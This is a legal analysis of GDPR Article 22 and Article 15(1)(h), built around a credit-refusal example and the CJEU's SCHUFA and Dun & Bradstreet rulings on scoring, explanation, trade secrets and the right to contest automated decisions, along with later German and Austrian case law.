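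Oversight could do more than an individual explanation to uncover discrimination, since an auditor can compare thousands of applicants. But an auditor who examined the model would not know that our customer had made one of the payments listed as missed. For her to challenge that error, the bank still has to tell her which data it used.

### Whether the bank owes her what she needs

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept that an explanation can help someone contest a decision, but they deny that the GDPR therefore requires one. Recital 71 does not state the purpose of the explanation it mentions, and no provision makes an explanation a condition of contesting a decision. They cite German commentators who regard explaining and contesting as independent safeguards. They also argue that the legislators would have included an explanation in the binding text if they had considered it necessary.

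They find the same gap in the information duties, which do not refer to Article 22(3), although an earlier draft referred to the whole article. They conclude that the bank need not even tell the customer that she can contest the refusal. They also read the duty to facilitate people's rights in Article 12 narrowly. On their reading, the bank must make practical arrangements, such as web portals for complaints, reasonable response times and access to someone who can change the decision, but need not supply information that would help her win.

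Their evidence makes it hard to accept Sarra's claim that Article 22(3) implies everything in Recital 71 that the article omits, since the legislators chose to put the explanation in the recital. But the argument that the text would mention an explanation if one were necessary goes too far, because an implied duty is by definition one the text does not state. The bank must also provide the customer with "suitable measures", and a complaint form is hardly suitable if the bank has withheld all the information she needs to complete it.

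An implied duty to explain should extend only as far as the right to contest requires. It could require the bank to disclose that two missed payments led to the refusal, and perhaps why it considers an odd factor relevant, without requiring it to disclose the whole model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell could accept this with little change to their proposal. They recommend counterfactuals partly because these help people contest decisions, but they want controllers to offer them whether or not the law requires it, including for favourable decisions and for decisions that are only partly automated. The Court of Justice later used Article 22(3) to interpret the right of access in Article 15.

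If the duty to explain rests on the right to contest, the explanation serves to help the customer challenge the decision, and a customer who accepts the refusal would have less claim to one. Bygrave's *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* offers a broader basis in "cognitive sovereignty", people's interest in understanding themselves and their surroundings. Bygrave considers this interest vital for justifying demands that machine processes be easier to explain. Customers have it even when they have nothing to contest, but it is much less specific than a list of possible challenges, so it gives a court little guidance on what the bank should disclose.

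### How the bank might handle a challenge

The value of an explanation also depends on what happens after the customer contests the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe four possible models and think the GDPR permits any of them. The table applies them to two of the customer's challenges.

| How the bank decides again | Does Article 22(3) cover the new decision? | One missed payment is an error | She was in hospital |
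|---|---|---|---|
| An employee decides without the program | No | Helps if the employee uses the same file | The employee can consider it |
| An employee decides, considering the program's score, her objections or both | No | The employee can discount the score | The employee can consider it |
| An employee checks the data and processing, and the program decides | Yes | The corrected score is 55, and she gets the loan | The score stays at 30 |
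| The program decides without an employee | Yes | The score is 55 if the system accepts the correction | The score stays at 30 |

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think that an explanation of the original refusal would make no practical difference if an employee decided afresh and disregarded the program. They are right about the points and the threshold, but the employee would probably still open the applicant's credit file and see two missed payments. The applicant would need information about that data just as much as before, in case one of the payments was recorded wrongly.

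They accept that, in the other three models, an explanation could help her identify wrong data, doubtful inferences or other flaws. But when the program makes the new decision, she can succeed only if her objection changes its inputs or rules. Even if the bank explained the refusal perfectly, her hospital stay would not affect the score. To contest the refusal because of her hospital stay, she needs an explanation less than she needs an employee with the power to depart from the scorecard.

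Article 22 protects the customer against the new decision, and lets her contest again, only if the program makes it, because a decision made by an employee is not solely automated. Sarra sees a paradox in this. If the customer asks for human intervention, she may lose the right to contest again. If she only contests, the bank might send her challenge to another program, again relying on contract or consent, and keep doing so with each new challenge until she asks for a human.

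Sarra treats human intervention as a lesser right that cannot exhaust the right to contest. An employee who checks that the system worked correctly and confirms the result has intervened, but has not heard the customer's arguments, so the customer can still contest the refusal. Sarra also doubts that a program could properly decide a challenge, because the challenge concerns what is particular to one person and the program relies on statistical generalisations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell are more willing to let people use each safeguard separately, since someone may want to speak to an employee without disputing anything. Article 22(3) fits their view, as it does not require the three rights to be used together. But it also entitles the customer both to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision, and in most cases she would be wise to do both.

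### The procedure Article 22(3) leaves open

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) treat contesting as a matter of due process, the principle that people should have a fair procedure when someone makes a significant decision about them. Proposals in the United States had focused on checking whole systems through audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, including those made by private companies. They regard transparency and notice as related parts of the process, and warn that people cannot challenge decisions meaningfully if companies implement these badly. An explanation is therefore one part of the procedure they propose, and its value depends on the other parts.

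"The Right to Contest AI" (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares the GDPR with other systems under which private companies handle large numbers of disputes, including the American rules on online copyright complaints and disputed credit card charges, and the EU's "right to be forgotten". It derives four models from this comparison. The models differ in whether the law sets a rule or a standard. A rule might require a bank to answer a challenge within 30 days through an employee who took no part in the first decision. A standard might require the bank to provide a fair opportunity to contest the decision, and leave regulators and courts to decide afterwards whether it did. The models also differ in whether the law concentrates on procedure or also gives people substantive rights, such as a right not to be refused credit over a debt they have paid.

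In these terms, Article 22(3) is a mainly procedural standard. It requires the bank to let the customer contest the refusal but does not specify the grounds on which she should succeed. She has to find those in equality law or in the GDPR's rules on accurate and relevant data. A standard can suit both a bank and a small employer, but it lets each controller design the procedure for complaints against itself. Kaminski and Urban observed that regulators had given no meaningful guidance on what the right was or how controllers should implement it.

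The article sets no time limit for contesting a decision. Under the GDPR's general deadline, the bank must tell the customer within one month what action it has taken, but this may not require it to finish the review. The article also doesn't specify whether the original decision stands in the meantime, which matters a great deal to someone whose account a program has closed, though little to someone refused a loan.

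The human intervention must come from the controller, so the reviewer will normally be a bank employee. The article does not require that person to be independent of the team that runs the program or to have had no part in the original decision. Unless the bank does more than the article requires, such a review seems unable to guarantee the impartial decision that Sarra considers part of contesting.

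Article 22(3) also does not specify whether the bank must give reasons for the outcome of the review. Without reasons, the customer cannot tell whether the employee considered her hospital stay or only looked at the score again, and she has little to support a complaint to a supervisory authority. Article 12(4) requires a controller that takes no action on a request to explain why within a month and to inform the person that she can complain or go to court. The customer can rely on this provision if the bank ignores her challenge, but if an employee reviews the refusal and upholds it, the bank can argue that it did take action and has to tell her only the result.

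## The SCHUFA ruling on when a credit score is a decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from an agency such as SCHUFA, so the company that refuses a loan may know little about how the score was calculated. SCHUFA calculates a base score for each person. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, described this score as the rate at which a group of similar people meets its payment obligations. SCHUFA adjusts the figure for the lender's industry and the type of transaction. Computers do this in bulk, without human involvement.

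After being refused a loan, the woman in *OQ v Land Hessen* asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The supervisory authority in Hesse rejected her complaint because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), which set conditions for using scores.

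When she appealed, the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22(1) if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If not, the Wiesbaden court asked whether the GDPR allowed the extra conditions in section 31. SCHUFA objected that the questions no longer mattered because it had given her enough information and already erased the score. The CJEU still answered the first question, in its first judgment on Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

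### Why the Court looked past the bank

According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the independent decisions of the companies that use its scores. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 2014, when it found no automated decision because a human had made the actual decision.

The Wiesbaden court identified a problem with treating only the bank as the decision-maker. Only the bank would then owe the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h), but the bank generally knows the score and not how the agency produced it. The agency does know, but would not owe her this information because it had made no decision. The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in her protection, and added that the agency's calculation would not be subject to the exceptions and safeguards in Article 22.

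The Court could perhaps have closed the gap by requiring the bank to obtain the information. The Article 29 Working Party took roughly that approach in 2018, when it said that a lender must be able to explain a score from an outside agency. But an agency that guards its method as a trade secret might refuse to tell the bank. The Court's solution gives the customer a claim against the company that has the information.

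The Court took the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn:

- **Decision.** The Court read the word broadly because Article 22(1) also covers acts that affect someone significantly without changing their legal position, and because Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". On that reading, the result of a creditworthiness calculation can be a decision.
- **Solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described the calculation as automated. The Court therefore considered this condition met without asking what happened at the bank.
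- **Significant effect.** Here the Court did look at the bank. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score by computer and a third party draws strongly on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The ruling does not make every SCHUFA score a decision, because the test also depends on how the third party uses the score.

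The Court also said that the prohibition in Article 22(1) applies even if the person affected does not invoke it, which rules out the reading that Thouvenin and colleagues defended.

### Contesting the score and contesting the refusal

When a bank draws strongly on an agency's credit score, the customer can now face two controllers, each responsible for its own decision. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 binds the agency "rather than just" the lender.

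The agency first needs an exception that permits its scoring. It usually has no contract with the people it scores. Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract with "a data controller", so an agency could argue that the customer's contract with the bank is enough, but it would still have to show that automated scoring was necessary for that contract. The Wiesbaden court looked for the exception in national law instead. The right to contest in Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by law.

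The CJEU reduced the effect of that limit by saying that the authorising law must itself provide at least for human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to challenge the decision. The Court reached this list by using Recital 71 to interpret "suitable measures", as Wachter and colleagues had thought later courts might. But the list omits the right to an explanation, which appears in the same sentence of the recital. The judgment therefore supports a right to contest an agency's score but does not decide whether that right includes being given reasons.

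The customer can dispute the data and the calculation with the agency. The agency can delete a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, correct a payment date and compute the score again. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, it must also tell the companies that received the wrong data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It cannot grant the loan or consider a salary it doesn't know about.

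The bank remains responsible for the refusal. If its own program refused the loan, the bank still has its duties under Article 22 and must explain its own part in the decision, such as the minimum score it requires. If an employee really did decide, the applicant has no claim against the bank under Article 22(3) and can contest only the score.

### One score at two banks

Suppose the agency gives a customer a score of 86 per cent because her file lists two missed payments, one of them by mistake. Without the mistake, she would score 92 per cent.

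Bank A refuses applicants who score below 90 per cent. Last year 1,000 applicants fell below that line, and its staff made exceptions for ten. This resembles the practice that the Wiesbaden court described, so the agency's score counts as a decision. A customer refused with a score of 86 per cent can ask the agency how it reached that figure. If she finds an error, she can have it corrected, which might raise her score to 92. Bank A would have accepted that score, but the agency cannot make the bank reopen her application. She can contest the refusal with the bank if a program made it. Otherwise she may have to apply again.

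Bank B gives applicants up to 40 points for income, up to 35 for its own records on them and up to 25 for the agency's score, and it lends to anyone with at least 60 points. The customer gets 30 points for income, 20 for the bank's records and 5 for her agency score of 86 per cent, which makes 55. With a score of 92 per cent, she would have got 15 points instead of 5, and the bank would have given her the loan.

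Bank B generally treats the agency's score as one factor among several, worth at most a quarter of the points. Another applicant, with 10 points for income and 15 for the bank's records, would fail even with the full 25 for the score. If the general practice is what matters, the agency probably made no decision. But Bank B refused our customer's loan because of her score, and someone who looked only at her application could say that the bank drew strongly on it. The CJEU did not have to choose between these views, because the Wiesbaden court had described a practice like Bank A's.

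The choice matters even if a program adds up the points at Bank B, making the refusal the bank's own solely automated decision. Bank B could then tell her that she lost 20 of the 25 points available for the agency's score, but not why the agency gave her 86 per cent. If the agency made no decision, the gap that worried the Court remains. She could still use the ordinary right of access to get her data from the agency and check it for mistakes.

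### Objections to the "draws strongly" test

The phrase comes from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU adopted it without defining it, so a lender cannot tell from it whether following the score in 70 per cent of cases is enough. Elsewhere in the judgment the Court wrote that the score "plays a determining role", which sounds stricter. The case was in German, and the German wording is closer to the stricter phrase. According to OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the contract must depend on the score *maßgeblich*, or decisively. Some vagueness is defensible, since lenders could stay just below a fixed percentage, but the two English phrases could lead to different results at Bank B.

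The test also makes the agency's duties depend on another company's conduct. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, whether a score has the required effect depends mainly on how much weight lenders give it. An agency may therefore not know, when it calculates a score, whether it is making a decision that the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. But it can ask its customers how they use its scores, or treat every score it sells as a decision.

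A third objection concerns human review. If a loan officer meaningfully reviews the application, the bank's refusal falls outside Article 22. But the agency's score is still automated, and might still be a decision, because the Court applied the requirement of solely automated processing to the agency's calculation.

Their review still matters to the score's effect. Officers who weigh other evidence will sometimes depart from the score, and the more often they do, the harder it is to say that the bank draws strongly on it. The difficult case is an officer who studies every file and nearly always agrees with the score because it predicts well. The rate of agreement cannot distinguish that officer from one who simply defers to the agency. It seems right for Article 22 to cover the score in both cases, because an error in the agency's file harms the customer either way. This also places little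 burden on the bank, since the officer's own decision stays outside Article 22.

The ruling's reasoning may apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others. If an employer followed a supplier's ranking of job applicants, there would be the same question of whether the ranking is itself a decision.

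### German courts from 2025 to 2026

In Germany, the dispute soon shifted to proof of the score's role in a decision. OLG Nürnberg, a higher regional court (*Oberlandesgericht*, or OLG), stated in June 2025 that a mere possibility that the score had influenced a lender was not enough. A month later, in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), OLG München denied an injunction against scoring to a claimant who had not shown that any decision rested decisively on a score.

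In January 2026, OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) went further by requiring the automated decision to have direct legal effect without a third party stepping in on its own responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment, which concerned a score that a bank later used and accepted a significant effect in place of a legal one.

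The higher regional court in Dresden had meanwhile ruled for four people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of those rulings that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. SCHUFA won the appeals, but much of the reasoning favours consumers. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers.

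Consumers now only have to show that a company received their score and made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, as the journalist René Hesse (2026) explains in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. If the presumption stands, the information that SCHUFA gave the four claimants in 2023 was insufficient, and the Dresden court must decide what else SCHUFA must tell them.

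The presumption would help our customer at Bank B, who cannot see how the bank adds up its points. SCHUFA would then have to show that the score was not decisive, and it may need the bank's help. Rijo reports that the judges were more doubtful about the base score, which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Their doubt fits the CJEU's test, because lenders never receive the base score and so cannot draw on it.

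Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can learn how SCHUFA weighs their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat. She thinks this reduces the right of access to a tool for limiting damage. Her objection applies equally to the CJEU's test, under which a score becomes a decision only through its use. Someone who has not been refused anything has nothing to contest yet, but may want to find a mistake before it leads a lender to refuse them. A list of their stored data will not always show which entries matter.

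### The replacement of section 31

The SCHUFA ruling also put the legal basis for German scoring in doubt. Section 31 regulated the use of scores but not their calculation, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision was enough to authorise SCHUFA's scoring. If it was not, SCHUFA had no legal basis and was breaching Article 22(1).

The federal government responded in February 2024 with a bill to replace section 31 with a new section 37a. The version printed by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, cites the ruling as one of the reasons for the bill. SCHUFA's *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten* (2024), an entry in the parliament's lobbying register, welcomed section 37a as a secure legal framework. *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), by CRIF, another credit agency, called parts of the draft contrary to EU law.

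The Bundestag adopted a largely similar section 37a on 17 April 2026, together with a law on consumer credit, according to a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament. Two months earlier, the industry association Bitkom (2026) had complained that the draft would not bring legal certainty and objected in particular to its complete ban on using address data. Section 31 had allowed agencies to use address data if they also used other data and notified the person.

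Section 37a took effect on 20 November 2026. SCHUFA had already begun moving to a new score with twelve criteria in the spring. Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, lists the CJEU's ruling and the planned section 37a among the reasons for the company's transparency initiative.

A German court that applies the new section 37a must check that it contains the safeguards the CJEU listed. The section must also comply with the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing, and the CJEU said that national law may not fix in advance the balance between the agency's interests and those of the person scored. If section 37a fails these tests and no other exception applies, a customer can challenge the score as unlawful even if every entry in her file is correct.

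## The Dun & Bradstreet ruling on what must be explained

After the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency whose score determines whether someone gets a contract owes that person "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice specified what this information must contain. The case began with a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

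An Austrian phone company refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer known as CK because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit agency formerly called Bisnode. CK complained to the Austrian supervisory authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold everything beyond what it had already told her.

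D&B had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not tell from this how D&B had forecast her behaviour. It held that D&B had breached Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to give proper reasons for withholding the information. The decision became final, but the court had not specified what D&B had to disclose, and D&B disclosed nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused because it thought D&B had already done enough.

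CK took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which had to decide which specific acts it could compel under the duty to provide "meaningful information". The court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) reports in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation.

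The Vienna court had reason to want D&B's information checked, because the score D&B sent to CK indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022 the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) asked the CJEU how much D&B had to disclose, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if the information was a trade secret. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA. That judgment did not answer the Vienna court's questions, so the court maintained them.

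### How the Court read "logic involved"

The CJEU held that CK could require D&B to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to obtain a particular result. The word "procedure" comes from the Czech version of the GDPR and "principles" from the Polish, where the English has "logic". The versions also differ on "meaningful", as Selbst and Powles had noted. Some call for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish for important information, while the German and English words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It concluded that the provision covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, and that Article 12 obliges the controller to present it concisely and intelligibly.

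Combining the meanings of every language version will nearly always produce a broad duty, so this part of the reasoning is not very persuasive by itself. It also does not settle whether the duty is to explain the system or the individual decision, since one can describe a procedure in general or as applied to one person.

The Court's argument from purpose gives stronger support for a duty to explain. It held that the main purpose of the information in Article 15(1)(h) is to let people effectively exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Those rights would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it. The Court then cited Recital 71 and adopted a sentence from the advocate general's opinion, under which Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated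 decision-making mechanism worked and of its result.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues denied that the information duties exist to help people use Article 22(3). The Court made that purpose central to its reasoning. Its approach is still consistent with their point that a recital cannot create a duty, because it used Recital 71 only to interpret a binding article. The outcome is closer to the view of Selbst and Powles, who judged information by what it lets people do. Richard de la Tour cites them for his own "functional" reading of the provision.

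The Court also implicitly settled whose "assessment" the recital refers to. If people must understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, the explanation has to concern the program's decision and must come before the employee's review. The drafting history supported the other reading, but the Court did not mention that history.

The Court seems to require more than a general account of the system, although such an account might satisfy its formal answer, which refers only to the procedure and principles. If D&B had really produced two conflicting assessments of CK, the Court said, it had to explain the difference between them as part of the "logic involved", which a general description of a scoring system could not do.

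### Three replies to one customer

The CJEU held that a controller may not simply send a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or describe every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

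Suppose an agency estimates the probability *P* that an applicant will pay her phone bills:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 0.4 + 0.02*a* + 0.25*t* − 1.1*c*

Here *a* is her age, *t* is the number of years she has lived at her address and *c* is the number of unpaid debts on her file. The applicant is 30, and according to the agency's file she has lived at her address for one year and has one unpaid debt. This gives *z* = 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.25 − 1.1 = 0.15, which is a probability of 54 per cent. The phone company only accepts applicants with at least 75 per cent, so it refuses her. The debt is real, but the address record is wrong, because she has lived there for six years.

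The formula is the most complete answer the agency could give, but it is useless to most applicants. Anyone who has it and the applicant's data can recalculate the score and test the effect of changing the data. The Vienna court's expert had thought that CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and knew how D&B had valued each item. That may be true of an expert witness, but the Court was concerned with what the data subject herself can understand.

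The agency could instead reply that it considers age, time at the current address and unpaid debts. Under the English text of the judgment, the explanation must let people understand which of their data the controller used, and a list of factors comes close to doing so. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the controller used the data. The press release is not binding, but its version fits better with a right to an explanation of the result. From the list, the applicant cannot tell whether her age, address or debt led to the refusal. The list resembles what D&B told CK about "equal weighting", which the Austrian court had already found inadequate.

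A third reply could start from the applicant's own file. The agency could write that its records list her as 30 years old, with one year at her address and one unpaid debt, and that it estimated a probability of 54 per cent. It could add that the figure would have been 78 per cent without the debt, or 76 per cent with five years at her address instead of one. The applicant could then see that the address record is wrong and that the mistake matters. With the correct six years, she would have scored 80 per cent and got the contract.

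This third reply should meet the Court's standard, but a shorter version might not. If the agency mentioned only the debt, its statement would be true and easy to understand, and the applicant would probably conclude that she had no grounds to complain. The Court said that a national court "could" accept information about how different data would have changed the result, but it did not say that one such statement is always enough. If an agency knows of several changes that would have altered the result, it should mention more than the one that suits it.

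In practice, the agency also may not know that the phone company requires 75 per cent. It can explain how each change would affect the score, but only the phone company can say whether the new score would have been enough. If the phone company's refusal is itself a solely automated decision, the applicant can ask it for its part of the explanation.

Richard de la Tour's opinion was more specific than the Court's ruling about what an explanation should contain. He said that the controller should describe its method, its criteria and their weighting, and give the reasons for the outcome in each case. The Court did not repeat the weighting requirement. It also quoted the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, under which the controller should explain the rationale for a decision "or" the criteria behind it. A controller could therefore argue that it only has to name a strange criterion, without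 defending it. Someone who thinks that her time at an address should not affect a phone contract learns from the third reply that it counted, but not why the agency believes it predicts payment.

A person who suspects discrimination gets even less, because she needs figures about other applicants. Richard de la Tour did not think Article 15(1)(h) entitled applicants to other people's personal data, though he suggested that anonymised examples could help applicants understand their own results. The ruling is most useful to people who want to find a mistake in their file or show that the program ignored something important.

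Whether a controller can always keep its algorithm secret is also less clear than many summaries suggest. Even if a formula is not enough on its own, the controller may still have to provide it along with an explanation. Advocate General Richard de la Tour wanted to rule this out because he thought Article 15(1)(h) does not cover details that no layperson can understand, but the Court quoted the guidelines' more cautious statement that the controller need "not necessarily" disclose the full algorithm. The English title of a Swiss commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, wrongly suggests that the Court forbade disclosure. Controllers may still send the formula if they add an explanation that the person can follow, as Richard de la Tour expressly said.

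### Whether the customer can check the explanation

The information CK had received seemed to be false, so an explanation she could understand would not have been enough. The Vienna court feared that the right of access would be useless if controllers could send incorrect information and nobody could tell.

Richard de la Tour agreed that people must be able to check what they receive. He thought the information had to show an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the controller's method and criteria and the result. The CJEU did not adopt this test and instead treated the data, the profile and the explanation separately. CK can obtain her personal data under the opening sentence of Article 15(1) and check whether they are correct. If D&B had made a separate profile of her for the phone company, she could obtain it in the same way. Article 15(1)(h) then entitles her to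 an explanation of how D&B produced that profile.

This deals with CK's contradiction, but only because she had noticed it. Suppose the agency in the example tells the applicant that the debt was decisive, when a factor it prefers not to mention lowered her score. Its explanation would breach Article 15(1)(h) because it would not describe the principles "actually applied". But the applicant could not find this out, because her data would be correct and the explanation would look plausible. The expert's list of comparable scores was meant to expose such false explanations, but it would also disclose other people's data.

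The ruling leaves such checks largely to supervisory authorities, which can demand any information they need from a controller. An authority can run the agency's formula on the applicant's file and compare the result with the explanation. This seems better than sending 25 strangers' profiles to every applicant who asks, but it depends on the authority having the time and technical staff.

### Trade secrets

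EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret and commercially valuable for that reason, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to Recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but this should not lead a controller to refuse all information. D&B had argued that protecting its trade secret justified disclosing nothing more. The Vienna court noted that Austria's Supreme Court and most legal writers regarded scoring algorithms as trade secrets.

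The Court laid down a procedure for handling trade secrets but did not decide whether D&B's method was one. A controller that believes it would have to reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the allegedly protected information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and determines how much the data subject may see. The Court took this approach from *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), where it had said that a national court may look at third parties' personal data first and then let the opposing party see all or part of them.

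Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act was incompatible with this procedure because it excluded the right of access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The authority or court must weigh the competing interests case by case. The CJEU had already said in SCHUFA that a member state may not prescribe the result.

Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, because a controller that owes only an intelligible explanation will rarely have to reveal its algorithm. The invented score suggests that he was a little too optimistic. The agency told the applicant that she scored 54 per cent with the debt and would have scored 78 per cent without it. Anyone who knows that the agency uses this common type of formula can work backwards from the two figures:

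ln(0.78 / 0.22) − ln(0.54 / 0.46) ≈ 1.1

If the agency disclosed the weight of an unpaid debt in its formula, a competitor who collected a few such replies could reconstruct the whole formula. That concern is legitimate, but it does not justify refusing to explain. An authority could let the agency answer in broad bands. The applicant would still know which record to check if she learned that the debt moved her from "high" to "medium" and that a longer time at her address would have moved her back.

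The ruling gives agencies and authorities less guidance on when the procedure begins. The Court said that a controller "is required" to hand over the information whenever it believes a secret is involved. Read literally, this would require an agency to send its formula to the authority every time it gave a customer a shortened answer, even if the customer was satisfied. According to the legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* on Mondaq, it is unclear when and how controllers should do this, and the procedure is likely to burden the authorities. The duty would be more workable if it arose only once the customer complained or sued. But an agency could then withhold whatever it liked at first and reveal more only to the few people who persisted, as CK did for years.

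The procedure also has a drawback for the person it is meant to help. The Vienna court pointed out that she may never see the evidence on which the authority bases its decision, and so cannot argue about it. Blasek objects that the black-box scoring Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA prevents people from effectively exercising the safeguards for automated decisions. The CJEU requires a neutral body to at least examine how the scoring works. Whether the applicant learns enough to contest her score then depends on how that body weighs the competing interests.

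### Whether Article 22(3) requires reasons unasked

In 2024, AlgoSoc welcomed the advocate general's opinion for bringing some long-awaited clarity to the debate, and the judgment does settle that people can obtain an explanation of a solely automated decision about them. But the Court was ruling on what a data subject "may require" under Article 15, and under that article a controller owes an answer only to someone who asks, as CK did. Many people whom a program turns down will not know that they can ask.

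The judgment contains an argument for a wider duty to explain decisions, even without a request. If people must understand the reasons for a decision to contest it properly, they need those reasons whether or not they have asked the controller for them. If giving reasons is one of the "suitable measures" in Article 22(3), the phone company or the bank would have to include the main reasons in the refusal itself.

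The Court did not go that far, and its reasoning gives controllers a good reply. It used Article 22(3) to determine the purpose of the right of access, and it described the rights in that paragraph as expressing a point of view and contesting the decision, without adding a right to an explanation. If people can get the reasons by asking, the right to contest is already effective, and there is less need to read an unwritten duty to explain into it. This reply depends on people knowing that they can ask. Articles 13 and 14 help somewhat, since they require the controller's notice to mention the right of access, but they do not list the right to contest among the rights it has to mention.

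Articles 13 and 14 could also support a duty to explain without a request, since the Court said that they form a whole with Article 15(1)(h). This changes little for the bank, which gives notice before there is a result to explain, but it could change more for a credit agency. In a passing remark about CK's missing profile, the Court recalled that Article 14 covers data that a controller generates itself. A score is such data, so an agency might have to inform people about a new score, and the logic behind it, within a month at most. Article 14 has exceptions, including one for disproportionate effort, and the Court did not consider how they would apply to agencies that calculate millions of scores.

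Because the duty to explain is in Article 15, it covers automated decisions authorised by law, which a duty based on Article 22(3) could not. If a program refuses someone a benefit under a national statute, that person can request an explanation. They would then use it in whatever procedure the statute provides for challenging the decision.

### Austrian decisions since the ruling

The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to decide what exactly D&B had to send CK. On 11 March 2025, the Austrian supervisory authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade association for credit agencies in a circular that the standard was now high. A general description of the scoring procedure would probably not be enough, and the reply had to deal with the individual's own case. The authority suggested that agencies might explain how different data would have changed the result. It also told them to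 show it, where necessary, any information they wanted to keep secret, and warned that it could fine agencies that failed to answer or to cooperate.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 in another person's case, which it had paused in July 2024 to wait for the CJEU. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), the complainant had received a three-page reply from a credit agency in November 2018. The agency denied making automated decisions and said it held no specific score for him. During the proceedings it emerged that in 2016 and 2018 the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" score of 2 for him, both of which meant very good creditworthiness.

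The agency relied on trade secrets and lost. It had not specified which information was secret and had not submitted it to the court despite repeated requests. The court gave it four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had applied. The case shows a practical strength of the CJEU's procedure. A controller that mentions trade secrets only in general terms and refuses to show them to anyone gives the court nothing to weigh in its favour.

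In a third case, noyb, a Vienna-based data protection association, filed a complaint on a consumer's behalf in August 2024 against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The supervisory authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) found that KSV1870 had breached Article 15(1)(h) and ordered it to provide an intelligible explanation within four weeks.

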